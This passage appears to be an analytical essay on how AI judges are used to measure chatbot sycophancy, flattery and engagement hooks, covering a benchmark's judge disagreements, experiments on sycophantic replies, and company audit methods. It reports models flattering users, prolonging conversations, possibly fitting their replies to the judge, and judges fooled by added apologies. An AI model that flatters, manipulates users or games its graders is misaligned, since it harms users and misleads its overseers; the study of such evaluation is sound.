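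After removing near-duplicates, the researchers had 322 real messages. They added 647 that AI models had rewritten to make a violation more likely. Three older models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4) answered the messages, and every rule that any of them broke became a check for that message. This produced 3,147 checks on 969 messages. Claude Opus 4.6 then judged replies from 26 models, four of which are also Claude models.

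Huang and colleagues repeated the judging with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows what share of the checks some of the models violated, according to each judge.

| Target model | Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge | GPT-5.4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.7 | 13.6% | 16.2% | 18.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.5% | 19.2% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.6% | 25.9% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.5% | 29.3% | 41.2% |
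| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30.7% | 32.4% | 43.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 33.1% | 30.1% | 44.9% |
| Grok-4.3 | 37.8% | 38.4% | 46.8% |
| Grok-3 | 67.9% | 62.5% | 70.6% |

The overall order hardly depends on the judge. Any two judges' rankings had a correlation of at least 0.96, and all three judges put Grok-4.7 first, GPT-6 Astra second and Grok-3 last. But the models' rates range widely, from 14% to 68%, so the correlation can stay high even if models with similar rates swap places. Claude Opus 4.7 did better than Gemini 3.8 Flash according to the Claude and GPT judges, but worse according to the Gemini judge. The GPT judge, the only one unrelated to either model, put the gap at 1.5 points, which could be chance.

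Absolute rates vary much more between judges. GPT-5.4 was stricter than Claude on every model, by 2 to 13 points. On "engagement hooks", meaning attempts to prolong the conversation or bring the user back, GPT-5.4 flagged 79% of replies and Claude flagged 49%. The claim that Claude Opus 5.5 violates 29% of checks is therefore incomplete without the judge's name.

The Claude judge may also be slightly lenient toward its own family. Its violation rates were lower than GPT-5.4's for all models, but the gap was 5.6 points larger for Anthropic's models than for the rest. Other companies' models with low violation rates also showed part of this extra gap, which left about 4 points for the Claude Opus models. A bias of that size is too small to change the conclusion that Grok-4.7 did better than Claude Opus 5.5, but it matters when comparing GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.5 led by 0.9 points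 with Claude's labels, 6.5 with GPT-5.4's, and 3.4 with those of Gemini, which is related to neither model.

In the main human check, the Claude judge agreed with annotators 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), close to the 88.9% agreement between annotators (kappa 0.76). This check covered only 90 replies, and the annotators were members of the research group. In a second check, with 20 replies for each rule, the judge's agreement with people was lower, at 82.2%. Agreement was 97.5% for invented personal details but only 70% for flattery, where people agreed with each other 90% of the time.

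The flattery result looks like the shared judge errors that Mukherjee and colleagues found. On the full set of replies, the three judges agreed with one another fairly well about flattery (kappas of 0.68 to 0.82). Their kappas with people were only 0.33 to 0.44. Twenty replies are too few to be sure, but adding judges probably wouldn't fix the flattery labels. The checks are also too small to show whether the judge makes the same errors on every target model, as premise 3 requires.

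**Changes between versions.** The evidence that Grok improved is strong by the standards of this field. From Grok-4.3 to Grok-4.7, violations fell by 22 to 28 points according to three judges from other companies. Huang and colleagues published the opening messages in May 2026, four months before Grok-4.7 came out, so xAI could have trained on them. The researchers therefore also tested models on 229 longer conversations that they have kept private, where Grok-4.3 violated 44.2% of the checks and Grok-4.7 violated 20.1%.

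The private conversations make it unlikely that Grok-4.7 had simply memorized the public messages. They don't rule out fitting to the judge, because the same judge applied the same rules to both sets. Human reviewers would need to compare the two versions' replies, without knowing which version wrote which, to find out whether Grok-4.7 still flatters people in wording that the judge misses, or has become needlessly cold.

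On the private set, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from fifth to 11th and Claude Opus 4.6 from sixth to 14th, mainly because they used more flattery and casual, human-sounding speech in later turns. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.73 across 15 models, so a ranking based on first replies is only a moderate guide to replies a few turns later.

**Ordinary use.** EUDAIMONIA can't show how often any of these models breaks the rules in ordinary use. The judges filtered 560,969 opening exchanges that looked like casual conversation down to 1,047 confirmed violations, about 0.2%. On the finished benchmark, GPT-4o broke at least one rule on 68% of messages. Most of the difference comes from choosing messages that trigger violations, though the two figures also cover different models. The 0.2% isn't a sound estimate of ordinary use either, because the cheaper judges must have discarded some real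 violations.

The benchmark could also miss problems that are new in a 2026 model, because it checks a rule on a message only if ChatGPT or one of the three older models broke that rule on that message.

The rewritten messages are another reason for caution. Seven people tried to pick the real message from pairs of real and rewritten ones, and they were right only 29% of the time. Random guessing would have been right about half the time, so they seem to have noticed some difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it, perhaps because real messages to chatbots are odder than people expect. Huang and colleagues instead take the result as evidence that the two kinds are indistinguishable. Even if the two kinds do differ, models' overall violation rates on them were strongly correlated (0.92).

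In another experiment, a simulated user continued 270 of the conversations for three more exchanges. When the first reply had obeyed a rule, a later one broke it in 46% of cases. Huang and colleagues conclude that rates for first replies understate what a user who keeps talking will encounter. Their conclusion is reasonable for users who open with messages like these, but it doesn't extend to all chatbot users.

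The researchers could estimate a rate for ordinary use from the same data by hand-labeling a random sample of the exchanges their judges discarded. If people found no violations in a sample of 2,000, the judges could have missed violations in at most about 0.15% of exchanges, and the true rate for ChatGPT at that time would be no more than about 0.35%.

### From a labeled reply to a harmed user

Huang and colleagues regard the behaviors as precursors of harm, but say explicitly that they don't claim a single violation harms a user. They base the link to harm on court cases, input from psychologists and research on what makes people like and trust each other. Much of that research concerns relationships between people, so it doesn't show how strongly a chatbot's flattery affects users.

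In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured effects on people directly in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined being in a conflict where an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their conduct. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their past in an eight-turn conversation with a chatbot instructed either to take their side or not to.

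Afterward, participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows how the endorsing replies changed the average rating on a seven-point scale, compared with the critical replies.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with warm or neutral wording | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
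| Imagined conflict, with a reply said to be from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real past conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. Yet people rated the endorsing replies higher in quality and said they were more likely to come back for advice.

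These experiments provide evidence that replies endorsing a user's conduct in a conflict affect what people intend to do, which gives more weight to a label that accurately identifies such replies. This evidence doesn't extend to every label called sycophancy. Warm, human-like wording had no detectable effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, so the experiments don't support using a warmth label as a sign of this harm.

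Combining the two kinds of evidence gives a rough estimate of how much a lower rate would help. Suppose a new version replaces endorsement with criticism in 10% of conversations about conflicts. If the effect matched the live-chat experiment, average willingness to repair would rise by 0.10 × 0.49, or about 0.05 points out of seven. The average is small because 90% of the conversations wouldn't change; for people in the other 10%, the average rise would be 0.49 points. This estimate assumes that real conversations resemble the experiment.

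The experiments had no neutral condition, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as approval. The gap could therefore arise because endorsement made people more stubborn, because criticism made them more willing to apologize, or both. The experiments also measured intentions after one session, and "dependence" in the paper's title refers to trust and a stated willingness to return. A claim that flattery makes users dependent over months would need a study that follows them for months.

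### What AI companies publish

Anthropic's release reports, called system cards, rely heavily on model-graded tests. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the company's methods for Claude Mythos Preview, the main audit had about 1,150 handwritten scenarios and 2,300 sessions per model. An investigator model plays the user, sets the target model's instructions and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. A separate judge model scores roughly 30 kinds of behavior.

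Anthropic also uses Petri, its public auditing tool, to compare Claude with other companies' models. When it released Petri, it published average scores for 13 models on behaviors including sycophancy and encouraging users' delusions. Anthropic called such metrics "inherently reductive" and expected other researchers to refine them.

An investigator that can rewind and try again is good at finding out whether a behavior occurs at all. But because it searches for the model's weak points, the scores can't show how often the behavior occurs in real use, where nobody is doing that. An investigator may also push different models in different directions, so comparisons between models depend on the investigator as well as the judge.

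Most of the published conclusions compare model versions. Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic also reported slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. Reporting both results is good practice because it shows readers that some of the reduction in sycophancy may have made replies worse in another way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes that model's mental health results as comparable to those of Claude Opus 5.

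A system card's claim that versions are "comparable" on mental health is hard to interpret without the judge's error rates for each version. Those rates can't be estimated from the hand-labeled transcripts that Gupta and colleagues used to check Bloom, because those transcripts come from a different tool. To support the claim, the system card would need to report who labeled the replies by hand, how many they labeled from each version, and how often the judge's mental health labels matched theirs.

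In October 2025, OpenAI published both automated and clinician evaluations of how its models handled difficult conversations with users who seemed emotionally reliant on ChatGPT. The automated evaluation rated a new version of GPT-5 as compliant with the company's guidelines in 97% of cases, up from 50% for the previous version. Clinicians who compared the new version with the older GPT-4o found 42% fewer undesired replies. Across the sensitive topics they reviewed, the clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

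The clinicians' ratings are better evidence of improvement than the automated score because they don't depend on the grader. But they don't validate the 97% compliance rate, because the two results use different baselines and agreement was measured among clinicians, not between clinicians and the grader. If clinicians disagree about roughly a quarter of replies, the compliance rate also depends on whose reading of the guidelines the grader's labels reflect. The conversations were chosen to be difficult, so neither result is a rate for ordinary use.

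### Measuring with judges or screening with them

In *Neither Valid nor Reliable*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) make a general case against relying on AI judges. They argue that researchers adopted AI judges before establishing that the judges work, based on four assumptions: that judges can stand in for people, are capable evaluators, can safely be used at scale, and are cheap.

Their criticism of the first assumption starts with the human labels. Researchers often validate a judge by its correlation with human ratings, but the people who gave those ratings may have had vague instructions. In one popular set of news summaries, people rated fluency on a five-point scale while comparing several summaries. Later studies tested judges against these ratings but gave the judges other definitions of fluency and other scales. One prompt confused a lack of fluency with "disfluency", which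 refers to speech. A high correlation under those conditions doesn't show that the judge and the people were rating the same thing.

As for capability, Chehbouni and colleagues cite studies in which superficial changes misled safety judges. Adding an apology to harmful text, for example, could make a judge label it harmless. They also worry about scale. Developers now use judges to produce training data, train models and test them, so one judge's mistakes can carry through the whole process. On cost, they compare judges to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site that researchers welcomed as a cheap source of human labels before concerns arose about data quality and the treatment of workers.

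Some of this evidence comes from older models, and newer judges are probably less swayed by an added apology. But the objections about human labels and about using the same judge for training and testing apply however capable the judge is. Chehbouni and colleagues still think that careful use of judges could make longer and more realistic tests possible and spare people from labeling traumatic material.

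The best-supported use of judges is choosing what people should read. To build their private test set, Huang and colleagues searched 55,207 conversations for violations after the first turn. At one minute each, a person would have needed more than 900 hours to read them all. The judges narrowed them to 236 conversations with 280 suspected violations, and a manual review removed only seven of these. Reviewers who know that a judge has flagged a reply may be inclined to agree, so blind labeling might have removed more. Still, this is an efficient way to find examples, and people make the final decision about each one.

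Screening fails when the judge misses the risky outputs. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) reports a small pilot involving ambiguous or conflicting instructions, in which a judge labeled 54 outputs. The judge matched Reynolds's labels 67% to 98% of the time, depending on the category. But it matched none of the labels on the outputs Reynolds considered risky, even though it could see what each correct response should look like. Reynolds concludes that the benchmark can help diagnose problems with test items and judges, but not certify a model for release or rank companies. The pilot can't show how common such failures are because it used few outputs and one person's labels.

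Reynolds also cites a benchmark in which judges received altered definitions of safety. The new definitions should have changed more than 15% of verdicts, but the judges changed only 5% on average. They followed the new definitions more than twice as well when the prompt presented the task as neutral classification. A researcher screening for flattery might therefore get better results by asking the judge whether a reply fits the written definition, without calling flattery a safety problem.

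Unless people also read some of the replies that the judge didn't flag, screening supports only the claim that a behavior occurs.

### Documenting the claim

*LLJ Cards*, by Chehbouni and colleagues, offers 45 questions for documenting a judge, grouped under five headings: the context, the evaluation criteria, the judge's development, the final pipeline, and the evaluation of the judge. Many cover basic details such as the model version and the prompt. Others cover information that researchers rarely volunteer, including whether anyone should measure the concept at all, whose values the criteria reflect, and what harm a wrong result could cause.

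It helps to know whether the researchers changed their criteria while tuning the judge. Huang and colleagues revised their rules until Claude's verdicts matched their own reading, which may be one reason that GPT-5.4 applied the same rules so differently. A reader who knew only the final wording and the 86.7% agreement could not tell that the rules had been revised this way.

The 45 questions do not cover the exact claim that the results are meant to support. Adding a question about it would help, because the claim determines which of the other answers matter most. Someone can repeat the test with just the model version and prompt, but a claim about real use also needs an account of how the researchers chose the conversations, and a claim about harm needs evidence from people.

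For EUDAIMONIA's result on Grok, such a statement could read: "On 969 messages that we selected or rewrote to trigger violations, Grok-4.3 broke our rules in 38% of checks and Grok-4.7 in 14%. Two other judges found drops of 28 and 22 points, and the difference also appeared in conversations we had kept private. We have not run a blind human comparison of the two versions. We don't know how often either version breaks these rules in ordinary use, or whether the change made users better off."
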